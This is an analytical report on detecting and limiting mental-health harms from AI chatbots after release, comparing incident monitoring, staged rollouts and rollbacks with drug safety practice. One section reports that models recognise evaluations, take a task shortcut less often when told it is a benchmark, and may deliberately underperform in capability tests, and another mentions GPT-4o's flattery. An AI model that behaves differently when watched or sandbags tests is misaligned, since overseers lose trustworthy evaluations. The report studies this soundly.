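Comparing large groups would give better evidence. To detect a 30 percent increase in suicide at two standard deviations, researchers would need about 1.1 million person-years of chatbot use and as many from similar people who didn't use one. OpenAI has more than enough users, but when one dies, the company may see only that the account is no longer used. Health authorities know who died, but not who used a chatbot or how much. A study like those drug regulators do with health records would also need the chatbot companies' usage records and strict protection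 for some very private conversations.

Even with linked records, researchers could mistake a crisis that led someone to use a chatbot for one the chatbot caused. They could largely avoid this by comparing users of two versions of the same chatbot, provided the company had assigned the versions at random.

Recent surveys mainly measure exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 35 percent of American adults aged 18 to 49 used AI at least weekly for mental health support. In a Florida Atlantic University study cited in Florida's complaint, 13 percent of teenagers who use chatbots reported exposure to suicidal messages, and 15 percent said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. These figures don't show how many teenagers acted on what they read, or how many would have come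 across similar messages elsewhere.

The complaint also cites the trial by Fang and colleagues, which can't show that heavy use of ChatGPT made people lonely.

### What OpenAI's weekly estimates measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the first figures on how often such conversations occur in ChatGPT, as shares of its weekly users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then. The last column applies the same shares to the 1.2 billion users of November 2026, although the shares may have changed since.

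| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Adding the rows together would count some people twice, because one person can show several of these signs.

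The numbers describe ChatGPT's users, and they would be well above zero even if it harmed nobody. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4 percent of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them was at risk for six weeks of the year, about 0.16 percent of adults would be at risk in a given week, which is close to OpenAI's 0.15 percent. The match is partly luck, since ChatGPT's users live all over the world and not everyone at risk would tell a chatbot. Still, the comparison shows that OpenAI's figure isn't evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Nor does the figure show that ChatGPT is safe, because it could include both people ChatGPT had made worse and people it had helped.

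The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. Suppose five of every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system finds four of them but wrongly flags three others. It will report seven in 10,000, or 0.07 percent. If ten of every 10,000 users show signs, and the system finds six of them and wrongly flags one other person, it will report the same figure, although twice as many users show signs.

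Tracking what happens to the people the system flags would be more useful, but OpenAI measures how well the model replies. In tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time across the subjects they reviewed, so they differed on what counts as a bad reply.

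### News reports, user reports and Reddit posts

People outside the companies who track harm from AI rely mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, listed 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it, mostly from news articles that volunteers had submitted. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, has a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories automatically. It had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

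A harm appears in such a database only if it is detectable, somebody recognises the part AI played, a record survives, somebody reports it, the database picks up the report, and the case fits the database's definition. If each of these six steps let through half the cases that reached it, one case in 64 would appear. A dramatic failure of a famous chatbot has a good chance of passing all six, but a slow decline in someone's mental health is unlikely to. Such a decline will usually reach the database only after a family has worked out the cause and told a reporter, so the database does little to shorten the attribution delay.

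Even visible accidents take time to be reported. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Later articles about old incidents may have lengthened that average, but a crash on a public road is much easier to notice than harm from a private conversation with a chatbot.

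Spontaneous reports are also scarce. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but most contributors send in articles they have come across. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no government outside the European Union, California and New York required reports of AI incidents or encouraged voluntary ones. Users do report harm in other ways. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received emails about cosmic revelations, which were in effect spontaneous reports.

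If there were a proper reporting scheme, analysts could look for chatbots that appear in an unusually large share of reports, as they do with drugs. They would face the same distortions, and a lawsuit in the news would probably prompt many reports about one company.

#### Searching what people post

People often write about their troubles online long before they contact a lawyer. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on 1,000 Reddit forums. They used a Gemini model to pick out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm or distress from AI and to sort those into 12 categories. About 80,000 of them, or 14 percent, fell under psychological distress and emotional harm, which includes a subcategory for severe mental health crises and self-harm.

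The researchers checked the filter on 100 posts, 50 that the model had labelled as harm and 50 that it had rejected. Of the 50 labelled as harm, 35 really described it, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts with that label may be false alarms. One of the rejected posts also described harm. Rowe and colleagues therefore report that the filter found 97 percent of the relevant posts, or 35 of the 36 in the sample. But the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted. If one in 50 of those rejections was a mistake, it could have missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found closer to 80 percent of them. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single missed post.

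This method can find problems that experts have not listed. It identified grief among people after a company shut down or altered their AI companion, a harm that a halt can also cause. Rowe and colleagues argue that the method detects harm sooner. A good test would compare the date when posts about a problem first increased with the date of the first news report or lawsuit.

The method has a serious gap for delusions and suicide, because people who have died, or who believe a chatbot has chosen them as a prophet, won't post complaints about the chatbot. Relatives may post instead, but only once they suspect the chatbot played a part. Reddit's users are also younger, better educated, and more often male and American than the general public.

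### Did harm rise while chatbots became safer?

Mengesha and colleagues used self-harm as a case study to separate two reasons why harm might increase: chatbots could be getting more dangerous, or more people could be using them. They considered conversations in which Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many of them the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

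The researchers could not answer this from news databases. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's results, they were left with one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. The 2025 figure is clearly too low. Three of the suits filed that November concerned deaths that year, and Raine's death and the two from a murder-suicide in Connecticut that August bring the total to six.

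The researchers therefore built an estimate from other figures. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 percent of them were American. The researchers used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots to estimate that all chatbots together had 34 million American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15 percent of these users had a relevant conversation each week, as in OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, and added up the weekly totals.

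They then used OpenAI's published tests to estimate that a chatbot replied badly 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Those with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
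| Harmful replies per conversation | 60 percent | 33 percent | Nearly halved |

On these figures, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell. With rough allowances for error, the researchers put the probability of this pattern at 59 percent. They gave a 32 percent chance that the data could not support any classification, and a 10 percent chance that both use and harm per conversation had risen.

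#### Testing the exposure estimate

The 243 million weekly users would be about seven in ten Americans of all ages. The true number is probably much lower, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey of people who had used chatbots for health information, in which 72 percent had used ChatGPT and 47 percent had used Gemini. At least 19 percent must therefore have used both. Double counting probably also grew as ChatGPT's rivals caught up, which would exaggerate the increase.

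The result still holds if the same calculation includes only ChatGPT's American users. Conversations then increase about 2.6-fold and harmful replies about 1.5-fold.

The 0.15 percent figure is a bigger weakness, because OpenAI measured it once, near the end of the period, and the researchers applied it to both years. In 2024 ChatGPT had fewer users, who may have used it more for work or less for personal problems. Harm rose faster than the table shows if the true share that year was below 0.15 percent, and total harm fell if it was above 0.25 percent.

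The fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on the estimates of bad replies, not on that share. Those estimates come from conversations that OpenAI chose because its models were likely to handle them badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The 60 percent and the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. That harm per conversation fell is more believable, since OpenAI also estimated a 65 percent reduction in inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm in real conversations. But that estimate is OpenAI's own, and Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's results to every other chatbot, including companion apps that may behave very differently.

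The yearly totals also obscure a decline in late 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, there were roughly 650,000 conversations with a harmful reply in July 2025 but only about 125,000 in December, close to the number for January 2024. Total harm would then have risen for a year and a half and fallen back within five months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period. A regulator who read only the yearly figures in early 2026 would have concluded that the problem was still growing.

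"Harm" in this estimate also means a bad reply, whether or not it injures anyone. A person may ignore a bad reply, or may come to harm after a hundred good ones, so the estimate is closer to a count of defects, like Tay's offensive posts, than to a count of people hurt.

### Deadlines that start too late

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of those general-purpose models must report incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds specific deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026.

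| Rule | Relevant harm | Deadline | Start of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A death | 10 days | The company becomes aware of the incident |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious harm to health | 15 days | The same |
| EU code of practice (general-purpose models) | A death | 10 days | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to physical or mental health | 15 days | The same |
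| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The company discovers the incident |

The code is the most relevant of these for a suicide linked to a chatbot. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for most uses. The delay would matter little here, because the Act does not normally class a general chatbot that someone confides in as high-risk. SB 53 would not usually cover a suicide either, because it deals with disasters, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and with some security breaches and losses of control. New York's similar law takes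 effect in 2027.

None of these deadlines shortens the time it takes a company to learn of a harm. If the code had covered Raine's death, and OpenAI had first learned of it from the lawsuit on 26 August 2025, the report would have been due by 5 September, nearly five months after he died. Halving the deadline would have saved five days. The 15-day rule for American drug companies has the same weakness.

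A deadline of this kind may even discourage companies from searching their users' conversations carefully, since they would find more incidents to report. A company that doesn't search may never have to report anything. A duty to monitor would deal with this better. The AI Act and the code both require companies to collect and analyse data on their products after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how. A regulator could, for example, require a company to review a random sample of long conversations every month and to ask consenting users about their health some months later.

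Monitoring can also give a warning before anyone is harmed, but the company then has to decide how to respond. OpenAI banned the account of a person in British Columbia over posts about gun violence, months before that person killed eight people in February 2026. About a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided the posts did not meet their threshold for doing so. An earlier report might have saved lives. But a low threshold would produce many false alarms when 1.8 million people a week may show signs of suicidal planning. If one flag in ten were wrong and OpenAI alerted someone about every flag, it would send 180,000 mistaken alerts a week. Some people in real distress would also stop confiding in the chatbot without turning to anyone else.

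## When a pause comes in time

A pause can help people who have not started using a product, and those who have used it too briefly for the harm to be unavoidable. The number of people it can help depends on the delays below. In the Tay, Galactica, Bing, Grok and GPT-4o rows, the times are for the visible fault, because nobody measured an injury. A dash means the dates give only a combined figure for attribution and decision.

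| Case | Onset latency | Attribution delay | Decision delay | People exposed at the halt | Harm after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN1412 | About 1 hour | Hours | Under a day | 6 | No new cases, as all six were already ill |
| BIA 10-2474 (Rennes) | About 4.5 days | Under a day | Under a day | 6 at this dose | 5 more people in hospital |
| Fialuridine | 9 to 13 weeks | 8 months for one patient, 12 hours for another | Hours | 15 in the last trial | 6 more severe cases, and all 5 deaths |
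| DES, vaginal cancer | About 19 years | A few years | 7 months | 1 to 2 million daughters | Probably hundreds of cancers |
| Rofecoxib | Probably months | Over 4 years | Sales ended the day the trial stopped | Millions | Unknown |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | 6 to 13 days | Under 6 weeks in all | – | 6.8 million doses | Up to 9 more known cases |
| Tay | Hours | Under 16 hours in all | – | Unknown | Unknown |
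| Galactica | Under 3 days | Under 3 days in all | – | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bing | One long conversation | 86 days from the first complaint | – | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok, July 2025 | Hours | 7 to 13 hours | 3 to 9 hours | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update | Hours | About 2 days | About 2 days | A large share of 500 million weekly users | Unknown |
| Character.AI, Setzer's death | Months, if the chatbot was the cause | 8 months from death to lawsuit, still disputed | 12 months to the limits on under-18s | Unknown | Unknown |

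The last column is unknown in every AI row. Doctors could count the fialuridine deaths and the DES cancers because they tracked patients after the halt. None of these AI companies has reported doing the same for its users.

Some halts stop nearly all further harm. The suspension of the TGN1412 trial spared the 18 volunteers who were due to receive the drug next, and switching off Tay or Grok ended the offensive replies at once. The vaccine pause was almost as effective because the clots appeared within two weeks. When harm appears this fast, a quicker decision helps a great deal, because the product has not yet reached most of the people at risk.

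With fialuridine, DES and probably BIA 10-2474, the halt came too late to prevent harm to many people already exposed. The FDA took seven months to act on the evidence about DES, and in that time doctors exposed another six to nine girls who would develop the cancer. The expected total was 1,000 to 2,000 cases, so acting immediately would have prevented less than 1 percent of them. Only exposing fewer people during the long latency period could have made much difference.

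Rofecoxib was halted late because people disagreed about what caused the harm. The pooled trials were already fairly convincing by April 2002, but Merck sold the drug for another 29 months, over two-fifths of its time on the market. A large placebo-controlled trial could have settled the disagreement much sooner. People also disagree about the cause of the suicides linked to chatbots, but the evidence there is much weaker and no such trial exists.

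Stopping fialuridine came too late for seven patients, but in time to protect everyone who would have joined the Phase 3 trials. The GPT-4o rollback is harder to judge because nobody knows whether the model's flattery caused any harm that takes time to appear.

### How large and how long a release stage would have to be

A staged release limits later harm, but the first group must be large enough to include someone who will be harmed. If a harm affects one person in 1,000, the rule of three gives a group of about 3,000 people for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. One case is seldom convincing, and the same chance of seeing at least three requires about 6,300 people. Seeing at least eight, the number in the first DES study, requires about 13,100.

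The wait before wider access has to last longer than the onset latency and the attribution delay combined. Suppose a product harms one in 1,000 users, the harm takes 13 weeks to appear, as fialuridine's did, and the developer admits 100 people a day. Admitting 3,000 people takes 30 days, and the last of them may not show harm for another 91. If attribution then takes a month, the stage lasts about five months and about three people are harmed. If 10 million people started using the product in those five months instead, about 10,000 would be harmed.

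Attribution can easily take longer than a month. If it took eight months, as it did for the fialuridine patient whose doctors blamed his gallbladder operation, the stage would last a year. Some people will also stop using the product before the latency has passed. If a third do, and the harm appears only with continued use, the developer has to start with 4,500 people instead of 3,000. No company will wait two decades to sell a drug, so no stage could be long enough to catch a harm that appears as late as the one DES caused.

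Common harms need a comparison group and many more people. Suppose 10 percent of users would become depressed during the study anyway, and the product raises this to 11 percent. If *p*₁ is the rate without the product and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. With these rates, *n* is about 14,700, or 29,500 people in both groups. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number:

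| Depression rises from 10 percent to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 12 percent | 3,800 |
| 11 percent | 14,700 |
| 10.5 percent | 57,800 |
| 10.1 percent | 1.4 million |

A trial of 29,500 people would be very large for most drug companies, but it would include about one in 40,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. If the chatbot raised depression from 10 to 11 percent, about 147 people in the trial would become depressed because of it. If it affected all 1.2 billion users in the same way, 12 million would.

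An AI company would have more trouble keeping people in the study than finding them. If 30 percent never answer the final questionnaire, each group has to start with 21,000 people. Starting with more people doesn't help if those who become depressed are the ones who stop answering. The company would also have to choose participants at random from the people who will use the product, because keen volunteers may react differently.

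### Why fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

After a wider release, a company can keep asking a sample of users about their health and watch for a change. A common method is to keep a running score. Each answer that would be more likely if the product were harmful raises the score, and each answer that would be less likely lowers it, though never below zero. Reaching a set threshold triggers an alarm.

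If the company wants at least *T* answers between false alarms on average, it can set the threshold at the natural logarithm of *T*. Once the harm begins, each answer raises the score by an average amount *D*, which is larger when the harm is easier to distinguish from the background. The delay, counted in answers, is therefore about

delay ≈ ln(*T*) / *D*

A higher threshold keeps chance from setting off the alarm, but a real harm then needs more answers to reach it.

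Suppose 1,000 users a day answer a question about depression, and the share answering yes rises from 10 to 11 percent. Each answer is very weak evidence of the rise, with *D* at about 0.00054. If the company accepts one false alarm every 100 days, the alarm comes about 21 days after the rise begins. The delay grows to about 26 days with one false alarm every 1,000 days, and to about 30 with one every 10,000 days. Real delays would be somewhat shorter because this threshold is cautious, but each tenfold cut in false alarms would still add about four days.

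That is a modest delay, so a company can also watch for many harms at once. If it tracks 50 and wants the same number of false alarms overall as with one, each alarm comes about a week later. A smaller harm takes much longer to detect. If the share rises only to 10.5 percent, detection takes about 100 days instead of 26.

The calculation assumes that the company knows the background rate and that this rate stays at 10 percent. Depression varies with the seasons and the news, so without a comparison group the monitor may raise a false alarm every winter. The monitor's delay also starts only when users begin to fall ill, so if the harm takes a year to appear, a monitor that needs 26 days will report it about 13 months after release.

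### What a rollback can and cannot undo

OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. No drug company can recover the medicine its customers already have at home that fast. But removing a model from one product doesn't always remove it everywhere. When OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the model available to other companies through its API, which lets their software use OpenAI's models. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the oldest of those versions; the others stayed available.

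A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot roll back the release. It can remove the download link, but people who already have a copy can keep using and sharing it, as happened with Meta's Llama. The developer therefore has to finish any staged release before publishing the weights, for example by running the model on its own servers for several months. Waiting matters more than it does for a model the developer can switch off, because a harm discovered later will continue for as long as people use the model.

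#### Models that retire before a study ends

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days later. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, released in December, was by then the most popular choice. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A year-long study of GPT-5 in ChatGPT that began on launch day would have been just over halfway through when the model was retired.

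Such a study could still be useful if it examined something that several models share. The FDA took a similar approach when it assessed sight loss across all GLP-1 drugs, whereas the EMA's review covered only semaglutide. Sycophancy, memory of past conversations and a friendly persona have all outlasted any one model, so researchers could randomly assign people to more or less of one of these and keep the assignment when the model changes. The results would arrive in time to affect the next model, although they would not reveal a fault peculiar to GPT-5. A finding about GPT-5 alone would mostly concern a product that ChatGPT no longer offers.

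#### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same in both. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report.

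A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about the direction or size of the effect. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, it will look safer than it is. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, also warns of models that deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities.

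The experiments so far disagree. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice spent a few days on this, used one artificial task, and calls the work very tentative, but the drop from 34 to 7 percent is large.

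*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and found that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description lowered its score. A model may therefore fail a test because it has misunderstood the test's purpose, and a company that relied on the result would delay a product over a fault that seldom appears in real use.

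Either error is a good reason to include real users in a release stage. Their conversations are ordinary use, so the model is less likely to treat them as a test. Measuring the users' health also avoids having to interpret the model's replies. But the stage has to look like the normal product. If participants use a special website with its own instructions, the model may respond to those.

#### Users who miss a model

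Stopping a product can cause distress. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests. Some users had grown attached to the model's agreeable style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) wrote that some users had also wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time giving users 15 days' notice.

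The company said it withdrew GPT-4o because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. If that means 0.1 percent of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week, it was about 900,000 people. Eight months later, some were still campaigning for its return. 量子位 reports that on 7 October one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, but not the training data or methods. Publishing the weights would comfort people who miss GPT-4o, but nobody could then withdraw the model if researchers later found that it had harmed them.

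Nobody has measured how many people GPT-4o's removal harmed, or how badly. Campaigners are easy to find, but people who felt relieved or moved on have little reason to post about it. Also, not every complaint is a sign of attachment. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called the change painful, but they also thought the replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

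Doctors reduce the dose of some drugs gradually because stopping suddenly makes patients ill. An AI company could also withdraw a model gradually, giving users notice and letting them export their conversations. This makes sense for a model that is merely outdated, but if a model is encouraging delusions, each extra week means more exposure, and the most attached users may be harmed most. The company could restrict the model at once and offer those users help, but it would first have to identify them. Protests against a withdrawal can also lengthen the decision delay next time, since a company that has faced one campaign will be more reluctant to provoke another.

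### Whether to hold a release back

Some companies' own researchers support release in stages. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, describes how developers of health AI can work up to a broad release. They first run a silent shadow trial, in which the system handles real cases but nobody acts on its answers, and then move to pilots in clinics and staged rollouts. Monitoring has to continue after that, because people change how they use a system as they get used to it. The researchers think complaints and reports of serious injuries are unlikely to be enough by themselves.

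The case for releasing early is that the public finds problems no tester would think of. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses the GPT-4o update as an example and points out that the many ways people use a chatbot are hard to foresee. It also cites an analysis of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, in which mentions of therapy, companionship and emotional support rose substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted this almost as it happened. A small, closed trial might have missed it, because people may need months to discover that they like confiding in a chatbot.

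Dai and colleagues propose going beyond release and public complaint, with a permanent system through which anyone can report a bad experience with a particular AI product. The system's operator would combine the reports and act on patterns. Social media mainly reveals faults that make a good post and affect almost everyone, so this system would help with faults that are obvious to the user but too dull or private to go viral. It would help less with gradual harm, because someone who doesn't connect their loneliness with a chatbot won't report it.

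Early release can therefore show how people use a product, but it doesn't shorten onset latency. Once the latency has passed, having more users makes it clearer whether the product causes harm, but past a certain point extra users only add to the number harmed.

#### What waiting costs

Delay also harms people. In the model that American vaccine advisers used, six months of vaccination at a slower pace prevented far more deaths than the vaccine's clots could cause. The benefit of a new chatbot is usually smaller and harder to measure, but a rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that an update has a one-in-ten chance of seriously harming one user in 1,000, that a five-month stage would reveal this harm, and that without the stage everyone would start using the update before anybody noticed.

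Waiting then spares each future user a 1-in-10,000 risk of serious harm but delays the update by five months. If the update is worth $1 a month to a typical user, waiting is worthwhile when avoiding one serious harm is worth more than $50,000. At $10 a month, the threshold is $500,000. Most people would accept the delay in either case to prevent deaths, but perhaps not to prevent a mild and temporary loss of confidence.

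The benefit in this calculation is the improvement over the version people already have, because they can keep using the old one while they wait. An update that makes a chatbot's tone warmer is probably worth very little per month. A medical tool that finds cancers doctors would miss may be worth a great deal, so a shorter stage or a larger first group would make more sense for it. The case for waiting is also weaker if earlier studies suggest the harm is unlikely. Using the same waiting period for every AI release would delay valuable updates too long and let some risky ones through too soon.

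#### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose stricter monitoring of medical AI after release in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. That review looked at gaps in reporting, so some companies may monitor their tools without reporting it. But Dolin and colleagues say the usual practice is occasional manual checks of average accuracy, which can easily miss a decline in one group of patients.

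Their method uses two tests. The first checks whether the patients or their data have changed since before release, for example because a hospital bought a new scanner. The second checks whether the model's accuracy has fallen by more than a margin fixed in advance. If a model was right 90 percent of the time and the margin is three points, the test raises an alarm when there is good evidence that accuracy is now below 87 percent. Each test has a known rate of false alarms. After an alarm, staff look for the patients for whom the model has become less accurate.

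Dolin and colleagues prefer this to letting a model update itself continuously, because regulators need a fixed version to examine and a self-updating model can become less accurate without anyone noticing. They acknowledge a trade-off among false alarms, delay, the cost of checking answers and how finely one divides the patients into groups. The proposal is convincing for a tool that reads scans, where a biopsy eventually shows whether the model was right. But the biopsy may take weeks, and nobody does one on a patient the model has declared healthy.

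Monitoring a model for changes in performance doesn't carry over well to chatbots, and Dolin and colleagues leave generative models out. No test like a biopsy can confirm whether a chatbot responded well to someone who is lonely. More seriously, gradual harm can occur while the model's performance stays the same. A chatbot that gives equally flattering replies in January and December passes a test for change, even if some users lost touch with their friends during the year. The same problem applies to the Polish colonoscopy study, because the software could have kept working perfectly while the doctors became worse at colonoscopies without it. Dolin and colleagues recommend that hospitals also track treatment and patients' outcomes, but they treat this as a separate task, even though it is the main one for slow harms.

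#### The proposal to evaluate AI by stage of life

In *The Watchtower Imperative*, an October 2026 proposal, Williams and Scurrell argue that developers mostly test AI as if every user were a typical adult. They divide life into six stages and list five factors that affect how a fault becomes an injury: how well the user understands what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning the skill it replaces, how much damage they can do by acting on a mistake, and how likely the system is to displace other people in their life.

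Outside evaluators would then work in three tiers. They would first test the system automatically with simulated users of different ages, and specialists such as child psychologists and experts in ageing would investigate the results. After release, evaluators would monitor real use as drug regulators do, with a separate baseline for each age group, because long sessions might be harmless for most adults but a sign of dependence in a teenager.

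Comparing each group with its own baseline can make a harm much easier to find. Suppose a chatbot raises depression from 10 to 16 percent in one of six equally large age groups and has no effect on the others. The overall rate rises to 11 percent, which takes about 29,500 people to detect. Testing each group separately takes only about 9,000 people in total, even with a stricter threshold to allow for six tests. The risk of vaccine clots was similarly concentrated in younger women. If the chatbot instead raises depression by one percentage point in every group, six separate tests need about 270,000 people in total. A company should test both the whole population and the groups it has reason to worry about.

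Independent evaluation would also help with the problem OpenAI had in April 2025, when its staff let good ratings outweigh the doubts of expert testers. Those testers did notice something wrong, so Williams and Scurrell overstate the case when they call companies structurally incapable of ensuring safety by testing themselves. Outside evaluators would have less reason to ignore a warning like theirs, but they would need usage data that companies now keep to themselves. Williams and Scurrell, who both belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers, acknowledge that evaluators can become too close to the companies they check and that audits can turn into a ritual.

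The proposal is vaguer about time and numbers. It measures coverage by the share of risks that have a test, a baseline and a threshold for action, so a month-long survey of 50 teenagers would count as much as a year-long trial of 30,000. Tests with simulated users can expose dangerous replies, but they can't show whether a chatbot makes people lonely. A single grave incident could also trigger escalation. Among a billion users, some will die by suicide soon after talking to a chatbot, whatever it does, so one such death is a sensible reason to investigate but a poor reason to halt.

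Williams and Scurrell also set no limit on how many people may use a product while the monitoring runs. A chatbot could reach a billion people before the first annual results arrived, so even excellent monitoring could detect harm too late to protect them. Limiting new users until the first group has passed the expected latency would make the monitoring far more useful. Regulators could raise the limit as results came in, and set it higher for products whose benefits are large and well established.
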